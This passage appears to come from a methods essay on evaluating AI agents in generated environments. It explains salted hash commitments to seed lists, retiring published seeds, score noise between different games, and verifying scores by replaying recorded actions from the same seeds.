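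Other researchers also need to know that the evaluator didn't choose the seeds after seeing the results. The evaluator can publish a hash of the seed list before the test and the list afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. But if the list contained only one eight-digit number, an agent could hash all 100 million possibilities and find it within minutes. Adding a long random number to the list before hashing it prevents this.

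Seeds are no longer suitable for testing once they are published, because agents can train on them. New seeds take little work to produce if a program generates the environments. *Tev* reports a median of 30 seconds of computing per environment, compared with hours of expert work for a task written by hand. But agents tested before and after the seeds are replaced will have played different games. If two equally good agents each play 100 different games, their average scores will typically differ by about 0.14σ by chance, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between games. To compare the agents more closely, the evaluator has to run both on the same new seeds.

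If an evaluator publishes an agent's actions along with the seeds, anyone can check the agent's score by restarting the environment from the same seed and playing the actions back open-loop, like a TAS. This works even for a language model, whose choices the seeds can't reproduce. A matching score shows that the published actions produced it. The playback works only if the evaluator has recorded every seed that affects the environment, including the noise seed and any hash seed that nobody set explicitly.
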